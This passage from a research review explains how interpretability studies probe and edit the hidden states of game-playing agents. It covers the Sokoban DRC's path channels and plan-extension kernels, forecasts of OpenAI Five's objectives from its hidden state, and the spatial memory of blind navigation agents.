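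The best-case scores would exceed the averages by chance alone, because they count a success if any of three attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work in 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly the measured figure. Deadlocks may well explain some of the failures, but the rise from average to best case is not evidence that they do.

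The success rates are so far apart because the experiments differed in several ways. Bush and colleagues edited a whole stretch of the short route at every step, and the long route they wanted also solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square and asked for any other direction, while the neighbouring squares still represented the old plan. Bush and colleagues also counted a success only if the agent completed the level by a particular route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues required a matching action.

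The gap is widest for edits to the agent's own path, from 98.8% to 7.1%. In Bush and colleagues' levels, both paths led to the same boxes, so changing the path left the plan for the boxes intact. In an ordinary hard level, a new direction for the agent often conflicts with the next push. In Taufeeque and colleagues' level with two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction on the first step was enough to decide which path it took. They conclude that box directions take priority and agent directions provide secondary guidance. If so, the two results are compatible, and the 98.8% measures how easily the agent can be steered between good options, not in general.

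Changing the information that the next-box and next-target probes read has little effect on the agent's behaviour. The target result bears on whether the network represents a target as a goal. Even for box directions, the copy of the map that probes read most accurately need not be the one that most affects behaviour. In a DRC that Bush and colleagues trained with nine layers and one tick per step, probes read box directions slightly better at the eighth layer than at the sixth, but edits at the sixth layer succeeded far more often.

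### AI agents repeat the investigation

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used Bush and colleagues' research question to test AI systems. In their system, Station, six language-model agents choose research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. The agents received the question, the Sokoban environment and a trained agent to study, but not the original findings, and they had no web access.

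Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 sub-findings. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. Other AI research systems with similar amounts of experiment time recovered 6.1% to 19.2%. When Du and Chung removed two mechanisms that encourage agents to persist with a line of research, Station's score fell to 57.9%, with a pronounced drop in the intervention findings. A language model graded the reports. One of the original paper's authors also graded six of them without knowing which system had produced each, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgements.

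The agents did better at finding the map than at explaining how it forms or using it to change behaviour. They missed the bidirectional search, in which routes grow from both boxes and targets. Du and Chung describe the agents as having trouble building on their early results rather than testing the idea and rejecting it, so this is weak evidence against the original finding.

The successful recoveries are only a partial replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The agents also started from the original experimental set-up, so the exercise does not test whether other kinds of agent plan in this way. The language models may also have encountered the 2025 paper during training. But recall alone seems unlikely to explain Station's score, since the other systems used some of the same models and recovered very little.

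### When the edits stop

Taufeeque and colleagues report that once they stop using edits to enforce a poor plan, the network usually forms a better one and follows it. In a nearly empty level, they edited the box directions to send a box along an unnecessarily long route. The agent followed these directions for four steps. When the researchers stopped editing at the fifth step, it took a shorter path to the target.

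They suggest that editing only the current square may be partly responsible, since the network could have restored the old plan from the rest of its state. It could also have worked out a new route from the visible board. The directions they added had a lasting effect on the agent only when the alternative was equally good, as in the level with two equivalent paths.

Bush and colleagues' high success rates do not contradict this, because the researchers kept adding the "never" vectors for the whole level. Their experiment shows that the map guides the agent while the edit is maintained, but it doesn't test whether the agent would keep to the longer route without continued editing. The agent in the nearly empty level still delivered the box after its plan had changed twice, so something outside the edited directions kept it working towards the target.

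### The same map in a network without memory

Both groups also found a plan in a ResNet, which has no hidden state to carry forward. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes' accuracy rose until about the tenth block for the boxes' directions and about the sixteenth for the agent's. The network seemed to plan the boxes' routes first and then its own, using successive layers much as the DRC uses successive ticks. Editing this plan also changed the agent's route, most reliably in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones.

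Taufeeque and colleagues studied a smaller ResNet with nine blocks. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5 on medium levels and moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The network recomputed the map in a single pass at each step, and the map did not improve as an episode went on.

A probe can find a long-range plan, and an edit can change it, even in a network that carries no memory from one step to the next. The Sokoban board always shows the walls, boxes and targets, so the same weights can derive the same route from them each time. Decoding a plan from the DRC's hidden state therefore does not prove that the DRC stored the plan between steps.

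The DRC's map improves while the board stays the same, whether the agent is standing still or pacing, so the network must carry forward at least some of its intermediate results. Another experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests that it carries forward the routes themselves. They removed a wall partway through an episode, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The map switched to the new route in three of their five examples but kept the old one in the other two, even though planning afresh from the new board should not have favoured the old route. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

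Two examples are weak evidence, and the network might have missed the shorter routes even if the walls had been absent from the start. A more direct test is to erase the map partway through a level and see whether the agent can continue without it.

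## How the Sokoban network builds and stores its plan

To erase the map, researchers first have to find which numbers in the hidden state hold it. A probe can locate them only roughly, because it combines information from many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the FAR.AI network one channel at a time in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026). They found that single channels hold the directions of future moves, and that the weights connecting those channels explain much of how a plan grows.

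### Path channels

The DRC's cell state c was less important than its output h. When the researchers replaced c with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by 21.3%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels. They therefore concentrated on the 96 channels of h, 32 in each layer, and labelled them by hand.

The researchers call most of the useful channels path channels. High activation at a square in a path channel means that a box or the agent will later move off that square in the channel's direction. Many of the channels are offset from the board by about a square, and the researchers corrected for this before reading them.

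| Group | Channels | Up, down, left, right | What activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 3, 6, 5, 6 | A box will leave the square in this direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | The agent will leave the square in this direction |
| Combined path | 29 | mixed | Two or more of these directions together |
| Grid next action | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The agent's next move, marked on its own square |
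| Pooled next action | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The agent's next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | none | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown | Unknown |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-lived information.

To check the labels assigned by eye, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activation from a list of simple features. Some features were visible on the board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and the rest described where the boxes and the agent would move later. For the box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.21 with the visible features alone and 0.66 with all the features. For the entity channels, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as one would expect if they describe the present board. For the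 unlabelled channels, it rose from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of them may also hold parts of the plan, in a form that nobody has recognised.

The detailed analysis covers one trained network. The researchers also automatically labelled the channels of four other networks by how well each channel predicted future moves, and found path channels in those too.

### Two moves over the same square

A map with one direction per square cannot store a plan in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this by using separate channels for near and distant moves. Short-term channels accurately predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead. Long-term channels, which include seven of the 20 box-movement channels, better predict later moves, up to the end of the episode.

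Suppose the agent must push one box right across a square and, some time later, push another box down across it. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel is active at the square, while only a long-term channel represents "down". The long-term channel sends a steady signal to the output gate of the short-term "down" channel. But the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel's input gate closed, so the "down" move cannot enter it yet.

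When the agent makes the first push, the network receives a new image of the board. Filters that respond to the new positions of the agent and boxes act on the path channels with the opposite sign, which removes the "right" activation for the move just made. The input gate opens, and "down" moves into the short-term channel. The long-term activation then fades, except in the channels for upward moves. This mechanism lets the network store a later move without the agent making it too early, and it erases each move as the agent carries it out.

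### How a path starts and grows

The encoder's two layers have nothing nonlinear between them. The researchers could therefore combine them with the filter that leads to a path channel's gate, giving a single filter that acts directly on the image:

A = W ∗ E₂ ∗ E₁

Here E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's 4 × 4 filters, W is the 3 × 3 filter leading to the gate, ∗ is convolution, and A covers 9 × 9 squares. These combined filters start the paths. In a channel for pushes to the right, they typically activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, so a path begins at both ends before the network has computed whether the ends can meet.

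Plan-extension kernels then extend the path. A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel influences another, or itself at the next tick. A linear kernel continues a path in a straight line. In the "right" channels, for example, one linear kernel extends a path forward from a box by spreading activation to the next square on the right, and another extends a path backward from a target by spreading activation to the left. A turn kernel passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path going right can turn down. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

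These weights reflect the game's rule that pushing a box to the right moves it one square right. In their ICLR abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as representing "part of a learned transition model", meaning a rule for how actions change the situation. The pattern is clearest in an average over many kernels. Many individual kernels also show it, but in most of them it is shifted or includes an extra square or two.

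Without a stopping mechanism, the kernels would extend a path past the target and into the walls. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative input at squares where a path should end. In one channel for pushes to the right, the kernels spread activation onto the squares of both the box and the target, and negative input from the encoder and entity channels cancelled it.

### A simplified example on one row

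The example is a row of seven squares, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The table shows a single channel for pushes to the right. In this simplified version, an arrow spreads one square in each direction per tick, and stopping signals keep the agent's and target's squares blank.

| Tick | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
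| 1 | | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | | → | → | | → | → | |
| 3 | | → | → | → | → | → | |

At the first tick, the encoder marks the box's square and the square from which a push would put a box on the target. The path then grows from both ends until the two parts join at square 4. After that, the channel shows five pushes to the right.

Adding a wall on square 5 turns any arrow that reaches the wall into a minus sign. Minus signs spread as arrows do, but override them.

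| Tick | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 (wall) | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | | → | → | | − | → | |
| 3 | | → | → | − | − | − | |
| 4 | | → | − | − | − | − | |
| 5 | | − | − | − | − | − | |

By the fifth tick, the channel no longer shows a push to the right. If the box could also go down, the "right" channel would now stop suppressing the "down" channel at square 2, and a route around the wall could start there. In the real network, activations are graded, each direction has several channels, and a path can grow by more than one square per tick because each tick runs three layers.

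### Dead ends and competing directions

The minus signs reflect a mechanism in the network. The DRC's output gate, unlike a standard LSTM's, can be negative, so it can reverse the sign of activation that reaches a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target came to a junction, where it could continue up the board or turn left. It continued up because of the larger weights in the linear kernels, then reached a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. Negative activation then travelled back along the path and weakened the upward route at the junction, which allowed the left route to grow. Four steps after the path met the second wall, the network had found the correct route.

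The network uses the same kernels to extend paths and to backtrack. When a path that grew backward from the target reaches a dead end, the forward kernel carries negative activation from there back towards the target.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its planned path went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, where a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that activations in short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions.

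That competition takes place among the short-term channels. At each square, they suppress one another until only the direction with the strongest activation remains, a process known as winner-takes-all. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were about equally active at first, but a slight difference between them grew until one disappeared within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels take no part in this competition, so they can keep a different direction at the same square for later use.

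### From the path to the next action

The plan for the boxes then shapes the plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" path into an "agent down" channel, shifted up one square. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find routes from the agent to the boxes. The grid-next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, and the pooled-next-action channels spread it over the whole board for the output head to read.

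The researchers edited each group of channels at 10,000 moments of play and counted an edit as successful when the agent took the intended alternative action.

| Channels edited | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7 |
| Grid next action | 98.9 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1 |
| Box movement | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 |

The two highest scores provide little evidence about planning, because the channels behind them only pass on a choice the network has already made. The score for box movement is close to the best-case score of 82.5% for probes, and the margins of error overlap. The gain over probes is larger for the agent's own path, at 53.2% compared with a best-case score of 20.7%. The 53.2% probably understates the effect of these channels, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the researchers found that the agent-movement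 channels matter only when it isn't.

### Erasing the stored part of the plan

With the channels labelled, Taufeeque and colleagues could remove the stored plan while leaving the rest of the network's computation in place. Simply setting the path channels to zero might have disrupted the network by giving it a state it had never encountered in training. They used a gentler method, which they call a single-step cache ablation:

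1. Go back to the previous observation and set the chosen channels to zero.
2. Run the network on that observation, so that the chosen channels fill up again from the board and from the channels left alone.
3. Use these recomputed values in place of the ones the network would have carried forward.

The chosen channels then contain only what the network can put into them in one step, although the other channels can still hold information from earlier steps. The researchers measured how much this reduced the solve rate on medium levels.

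| Channels without long-term storage | Number | Drop in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9 |

There are more path channels than other channels, so one would expect removing storage from all of them to cause a larger drop. The random selection controlled for this by affecting 37 channels in each case, and the drop was still about four times as large for path channels.

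This is the most direct evidence that the DRC carries its plan from step to step. The walls, boxes and targets were visible throughout the test, and the network could still run all its usual computation on them. If it recomputed the plan at every step, as the ResNet does, losing the stored values should have made little difference. Probes and direct edits can't show that a plan is carried between steps, because both also succeed in the ResNet.

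The comparison with the ResNet also shows that a network can solve many Sokoban levels without storing its plan. The same group's ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels, against 76.6% for the intact DRC. Without its stored paths, the DRC solved about 32% if the 57.6% drop is relative to its intact figure, or about 19% if the drop is in percentage points. Both figures are well below the ResNet's, which shows that the DRC's trained weights depend on the stored plan.

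The choice of levels probably made the drop larger, because the medium set consists of levels that a small DRC failed to solve without carried state. The drop might be much smaller on the unfiltered levels that the network trained on.

The test also combines two uses of memory, building a plan and keeping it. The DRC needs several steps to finish a long plan, so removing storage throughout an episode prevents both. Researchers could separate them by letting the plan settle, erasing it once, and then letting the network run without further erasure. If the agent recovered after a few steps, it would have lost only computing time. For now, the result shows that the network carries paths forward and relies on them, but those paths may often be unfinished.

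The other 37 channels include the entity channels, most of which mark the targets. The network can read the targets from the board again at each step, and the small drop for this group suggests that it depends much less on a stored copy of them than on a stored route. The group also includes the unlabelled channels, so the test does not isolate the effect of the targets.

### Larger boards

The same kernels apply at every square, so in principle the network could extend a path on a board of any size. The output head doesn't work on larger boards because it has a separate weight for every position on a 10 × 10 grid. In their earlier probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head with probes that read the next action at each square, and combined them into a single choice. The replacement has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the head, and was 77.9% accurate on medium levels.

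They tested this version on puzzle collections from outside the training set. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within 10 × 10, 38 of 203 with one side longer than 10, and 64 of 484 with both sides longer than 10. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards. Some of its failures may be due to the cruder output rather than the plan, and the larger puzzles may also be harder for reasons other than size.

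A simpler test isolates path length. The researchers built square levels in which the agent must push boxes through zigzag lanes, along a route that is long but involves no difficult choices. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the levels it failed, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route.

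Extra ticks did not help because activation in the path channels weakens with distance rather than with time. On a 40 × 40 version of the level with the two dead ends, activation faded as the path grew, and the network couldn't extend a path beyond 10 to 15 squares. If, for example, each square received 80% of the activation of the square before it, only 11% would remain after 10 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain h by 1.2, without retraining the network. It then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the level with the two dead ends at sizes up to 40 × 40. In the illustration above, the fraction passed on would rise from 80% to 96%, leaving 66% after 10 squares. Paths still faded on much larger boards.

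The paper's main text reports that multiplying the weights by 1.4 works on the 40 × 40 level, but its appendix reports that 1.2 works and 1.4 fails, with the plan stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changing chaotically. The appendix is more believable because it shows the activations in both cases. With a factor of 1.4, the fraction in the illustration would be 112%, so stray activations would grow as they spread, and negative ones might no longer be able to clear a wrong path. The success at 1.2 strongly supports the account of plan-extension kernels, because the researchers used that account to choose which weights to change, and the change fixed the failure it predicted.

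### Whether activation measures value

In the winner-takes-all process, the strongest path survives. The June 2025 version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues treated this strength as a learned value function, meaning an estimate of how good each plan is. It compared the negative activation that spreads from a wall to the way a chess program passes a bad outcome back to the moves that led to it. The ICLR abstract is more cautious. It describes the paths, the kernels and the backtracking but makes no mention of a value function. The wording of the conference slides falls in between. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list "sort of a value function" among the parts they identified. (They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a claim that depends partly on this reading.)

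One of their experiments counts against the stronger wording. They built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route because its straight final stretch reached the target with stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

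The longer route incurs at least 0.6 more in step penalties. An estimate of future reward should reflect this difference, but the activations do not, as the June 2025 version acknowledges. In ordinary play the network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The activation therefore seems to measure how strongly a path has connected, which often indicates the better plan but does not estimate its reward.

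The network's output head estimates future reward, but this estimate probably depends on the plan rather than being used to choose it. In their probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the estimate nearly as well from each channel's average over the board as from the whole state. They suggest that such a probe indirectly counts the squares the agent still has to cross. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines possible positions one by one, and found that the number of positions A* had to examine was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. This is easier to explain if the network extends many paths at once than if it works through alternatives as A* does.

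### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. The researchers also tried several standard methods for finding structure in networks, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, but none worked well. Sparse autoencoders try to break activations into simpler features. In the probe study, their features for the next action were less accurate than single channels, with F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average.

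Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. Slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. The path channels show where each box will go, but the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch between boxes.

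## Predicting the Dota 2 agents' objectives from their hidden state

Dota 2 is a much larger game than Sokoban, and its players see only part of the map. Two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners, with towers along the approaches, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five recurrent networks, beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) used the networks' hidden states to predict which towers the agents would attack, and concluded that the agents plan objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

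### A long game and a short training window

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. Each hero has its own copy of one network, built around an LSTM with 4,096 units. The copies have identical weights but separate hidden states. Each copy chooses an action every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 actions in a game of about 45 minutes.

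The agents' design does not divide the game into goals and subgoals. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected games this long to require such a division, an approach known as hierarchical reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2018) reported that long-term planning had emerged "contrary to our own expectations".

Recurrent networks learn what to store by passing a training signal back through earlier steps. In OpenAI Five the signal went back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so the network never received a direct correction for forgetting something from a minute earlier. Learning over longer periods depended on the network's estimate of future reward. An action that leads to a higher estimate becomes more likely, even if the reward is minutes away. The discount factor was 1 − 1/6300 per step, which gives a horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes. In a separate experiment, Berner and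 colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons longer than its original three minutes. Its win rate rose with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes. The agent had evidently learned to act for distant rewards, but that tendency could lie entirely in the weights.

Raiman and colleagues also expected to find plans in the hidden state. They reasoned that the LSTM's memory was one of the few things that could keep an agent's actions consistent over long stretches of the game. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the agent's input could also keep its actions consistent. At every step the agent receives about 16,000 values, including its previous action and the position and health of every visible unit. If the situation changes slowly, an agent that chooses its target anew at each step will still act consistently, as the memoryless ResNet did in Sokoban. Even for enemy heroes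 out of sight, the input includes the last observation and how long ago it was made.

### Labels that fade with distance

The decoders are small networks of fully connected layers that take the LSTM's hidden state as input. Raiman and colleagues trained them to forecast several kinds of event, including whether a hero would help destroy a particular enemy building, where it would go, and whether the enemy would destroy one of its own team's buildings. For events like these, the label at step t is

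y(t) = max(γ · y(t+1), x(t)),  γ = 1 − 1/900

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. Counting back from the event, the label shrinks by one part in 900 at each step. A tower that falls in 60 seconds is 450 steps away, so its label is (1 − 1/900)^450, or about 0.61.

| Time until the tower falls | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
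| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 | 0.08 |

A decoder's output therefore combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.61 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in 60 seconds, or that it has a 78% chance of falling in 30. For rewards such as kills, the researchers replaced the maximum with a sum, y(t) = γ · y(t+1) + x(t), so that several kills count for more than a single kill. They predicted the winner of the game without discounting for time.

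The training data came in slices of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, so the event often fell outside the slice. When it did, the researchers used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice to calculate the earlier labels. Suppose a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins. At the end of the slice, the fall is still 26 seconds away, and an accurate decoder outputs 0.81. Discounting that value back over 256 steps multiplies it by 0.75, which gives 0.61 at the start, the same label as before. The method needs no record of the full game, but the decoder's errors can spread from one slice to another.

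### Forecasts in self-play and against OG

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. They converted the outputs into yes-or-no predictions using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. Hidden states from later in training generally gave better forecasts. Accuracy for the team's own objectives peaked at about version 10,000 of the weights, while accuracy for the enemy's objectives kept rising through version 56,000, the last one tested.

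The researchers measured how far ahead the decoders could predict by recording the earliest correct prediction of each event. This measure is generous because it covers only events that happened and does not show how often equally early predictions were wrong.

In the first game of the match against OG, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. When the team reached it 27 seconds later, the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack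 would continue.

Berner and colleagues describe a similar case from the first game. When two heroes attacked a tower, the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. The probability fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away, although the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later.

Berner and colleagues say that the heroes changed their plan, but the fall in the forecast can't show whether the agent stopped trying to destroy the tower. The label records only whether a hero takes part in destroying the building, so it is zero both when the hero abandons the attack and when it keeps attacking without success. The forecast should fall in either case when a defender arrives.

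### Forecast or intention

Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The reward scheme makes the second possibility plausible. Destroying a tower earns 2.25 to 4.5 points before an adjustment for game time, compared with 5 for winning the game. The agent receives two-thirds of the tower reward gradually, as the tower loses health. An agent that always did the most damage within reach would also attack towers in a predictable order.

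Some of the decoders' successes cannot come from information about the agent's intentions. The decoders also predict the enemy's objectives, but the enemy's plans, if it has any, are in its own hidden states. In self-play the enemy is a current or past version of the same network, so the agent's own tendencies may help predict what the enemy will do. The decoders predicted deaths as well, which the agents' reward penalises. In one case, a hero's decoder predicted that it would die, but it narrowly escaped.

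Raiman and colleagues also replayed the first OG game through networks from a separate training run, which had not played in the match. As training progressed, these networks' estimates of the chance of winning approached those of the network that had played. They were effectively spectators, so their estimates reflected the state of the game. The same method could test whether the tower forecasts depend on an intention stored in the player. They would not if a spectator's hidden state predicted attacks as well as the player's did. Raiman and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with decoders trained directly on the observations.

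Short-term forecasts are possible from the game state alone. In *Time to Die*, Katona, Spick and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict which heroes would die within five seconds, using 7,311 Dota 2 games between professional and semi-professional human players. The network had no access to the players' inner states. It predicted 72.5% of deaths, and 37.7% of its predictions of death were correct, although deaths made up only about 1% of the data. Precision dropped sharply with windows of up to 20 seconds, so the result doesn't show whether the game state would be enough to forecast a tower attack a minute ahead.

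There is also a reason to expect information about towers in the hidden state whether or not the agent plans. The network estimates future reward as a linear function of the LSTM's state, and destroying towers is a large part of that reward. The state therefore has to contain some information about how soon towers will fall, though the part of the network that chooses actions may not use it.

Training the decoders could also have changed what the hidden state contained. Berner and colleagues report that the win-probability output passed a very small training signal back into the LSTM, so the win forecasts can't be attributed entirely to what the agent learned from reward. The researchers blocked this signal for the other outputs, including the tower forecasts.

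Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, distinguish what an agent expects from what will happen. They prove that an agent's value estimates alone cannot always show which outcome it expects. If two paths each lead to a reward of 2, the starting point is worth 2 whichever path the agent means to take. They therefore record, during training, the future states that contribute to each estimate. In blackjack, this record showed that a poorly trained agent stopped taking cards early because its estimates exaggerated the risk of going bust. A decoder trained on real games would have learned how often the agent actually went bust and missed this mistaken expectation. The OpenAI Five decoders also learned from real outcomes. The hidden state contains more than a value estimate, so the proof does not rule out finding an intention there.

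Because the decoders have several layers, they may also have computed some of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the hidden state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checked for this with probes that predicted a language model's moves in a navigation task from its activations. The best probe had two layers and predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy, against 25% by chance. It beat a four-layer probe, which should have had the advantage if the probes had been solving the navigation task themselves.

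None of these checks would show that the decoded information affects what the agent does. Bush and colleagues later tested this in the Sokoban agent by editing its hidden state to see whether its route would change. Raiman and colleagues did not run a similar test to see whether the team would attack a different tower. The OpenAI Five study therefore shows that the hidden state helps predict objectives up to about 90 seconds ahead, but it does not show that the agent stores those objectives and acts on them.

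### Comparing agents that plan with agents that don't

Decoders might reveal more about planning if they were tested on both agents that are known to plan and agents that are not. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) made this comparison in Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained one deep network to predict an agent's next five actions and another to predict whether it would step on a blue tile within five steps. The baseline predictor received only the current state and action, while the other predictors also received part of the agent's inner state, the computations behind its choice of action.

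| Agent | How it works | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Plans with a learned model | The imagined sequence of moves that its search visited most |
| Thinker | Plans with a learned model | All its imagined sequences |
| DRC | Recurrent, with no explicit model | The LSTM hidden states |
| IMPALA | No explicit model and no sign of planning | The last convolutional layer |

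The inner state made action prediction much more accurate for MuZero and Thinker, with smaller gains for the DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues call both smaller gains moderate in the paper, but in their conference slides they call the DRC's moderate and IMPALA's minimal. They see the ranking as consistent with how much each agent plans.

The format of the inner state may explain part of the gap. MuZero's predictor received a list of intended moves, which it could nearly copy, while the DRC's predictor had to decode thousands of activations. The DRC may therefore store more of a plan than its predictor extracted. The modest gain is also consistent with Bush and colleagues' finding that the DRC's map shows where the agent will go but not when.

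The blue-tile result is harder to reconcile with that map. The inner state didn't improve predictions for the DRC or IMPALA, and Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents probably ignore the tile because it doesn't matter to them. But Bush and colleagues could read from the DRC whether the agent would step onto any given square, which should include a blue one. The five-step limit may explain the difference, since a square on the planned route doesn't count if the agent reaches it on the sixth step. The predictor may also have missed information that was there.

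Chung and colleagues then tried to predict the agents' behavior without access to their inner state. They trained a model of the environment, ran the DRC and IMPALA agents inside it, and gave the simulated runs to the predictor. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' inner states. IMPALA's future could therefore be highly predictable without a stored plan, because running its policy forward was enough to predict what it would do.

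The simulation method was more sensitive to a poor model. When the researchers used a smaller model, made the environment random or hid part of it, predictions from inner states generally lost less accuracy than simulation did. Dota 2 has hidden areas and opponents whose moves are hard to simulate, so hidden-state decoders may be the more practical way to forecast an agent's behaviour there, even if they don't reveal its plans.

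## Remembered places in navigation and foraging agents

OpenAI Five's input included the last known positions of enemy heroes out of sight, so the agents did not have to remember them. An agent crossing an unfamiliar building is not given the layout, so it can avoid a dead end it has already tried only if its hidden state keeps some record of the attempt. Researchers have found good evidence of such records in agents that cross houses without sight, and weaker evidence in agents that forage for food in a large world. Remembering places is different from storing a choice of where to go, and both kinds of agent can get where to go from their input.

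### Crossing a house without sight

Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained "blind" agents to find their way through scanned buildings. The work won one of four outstanding paper awards at a major machine-learning conference, according to Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023). An agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of a target. At every step it receives its previous action and four readings:

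- the target's location relative to the starting point
- its own position relative to the starting point
- its heading
- its distance from the target, capped at half a metre

The agent has no camera or touch sensor. It can detect a wall only because a forward move into one changes its position less than usual. A linear probe on the hidden state could predict whether the last action had caused a collision.

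The agent receives the target's location at every step, so it never has to remember its destination. It does not have to remember its own position either. It is not given the layout of the building, which it can store only in the hidden and cell states of a three-layer LSTM. These states contain 3,072 numbers in total.

Training took about two billion steps in 483 buildings. At each step, the reward was the reduction in walking distance to the target minus a small time penalty, with a bonus of 2.5 for success. In 18 new buildings, with targets up to 30 metres away, the agents succeeded about 95% of the time, but their routes were inefficient. The researchers scored each route by dividing the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the agent's path, with zero for a failure, and the average was 62.9%. The agents often followed walls and went into places they then had to leave.

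To find out how far back a trained agent remembers, the researchers limited its memory to the most recent steps. The agent used about the last 1,000 steps. This figure is approximate because shortening the agent's history in effect starts the episode from a place where it might have behaved differently. Agents trained with limited memory also did better with more of it, though the compute needed for training limited that test to 256 steps. Georgia Tech reports that agents with no memory failed entirely.

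The agents had to remember the layout only because it was new each time. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it stopped following walls and scored 99%. Training could store that building's layout in the weights, so the agent didn't need to discover it during the run.

### What the agents remember and forget

The researchers next trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final hidden state, showing where the agent could walk within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by the area it shared with the true plan, divided by the area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%. When they moved an agent with random weights along the same paths and trained a network to read its state, the score was 12.5%. Training to navigate therefore caused the LSTM to keep spatial information that an untrained LSTM loses.

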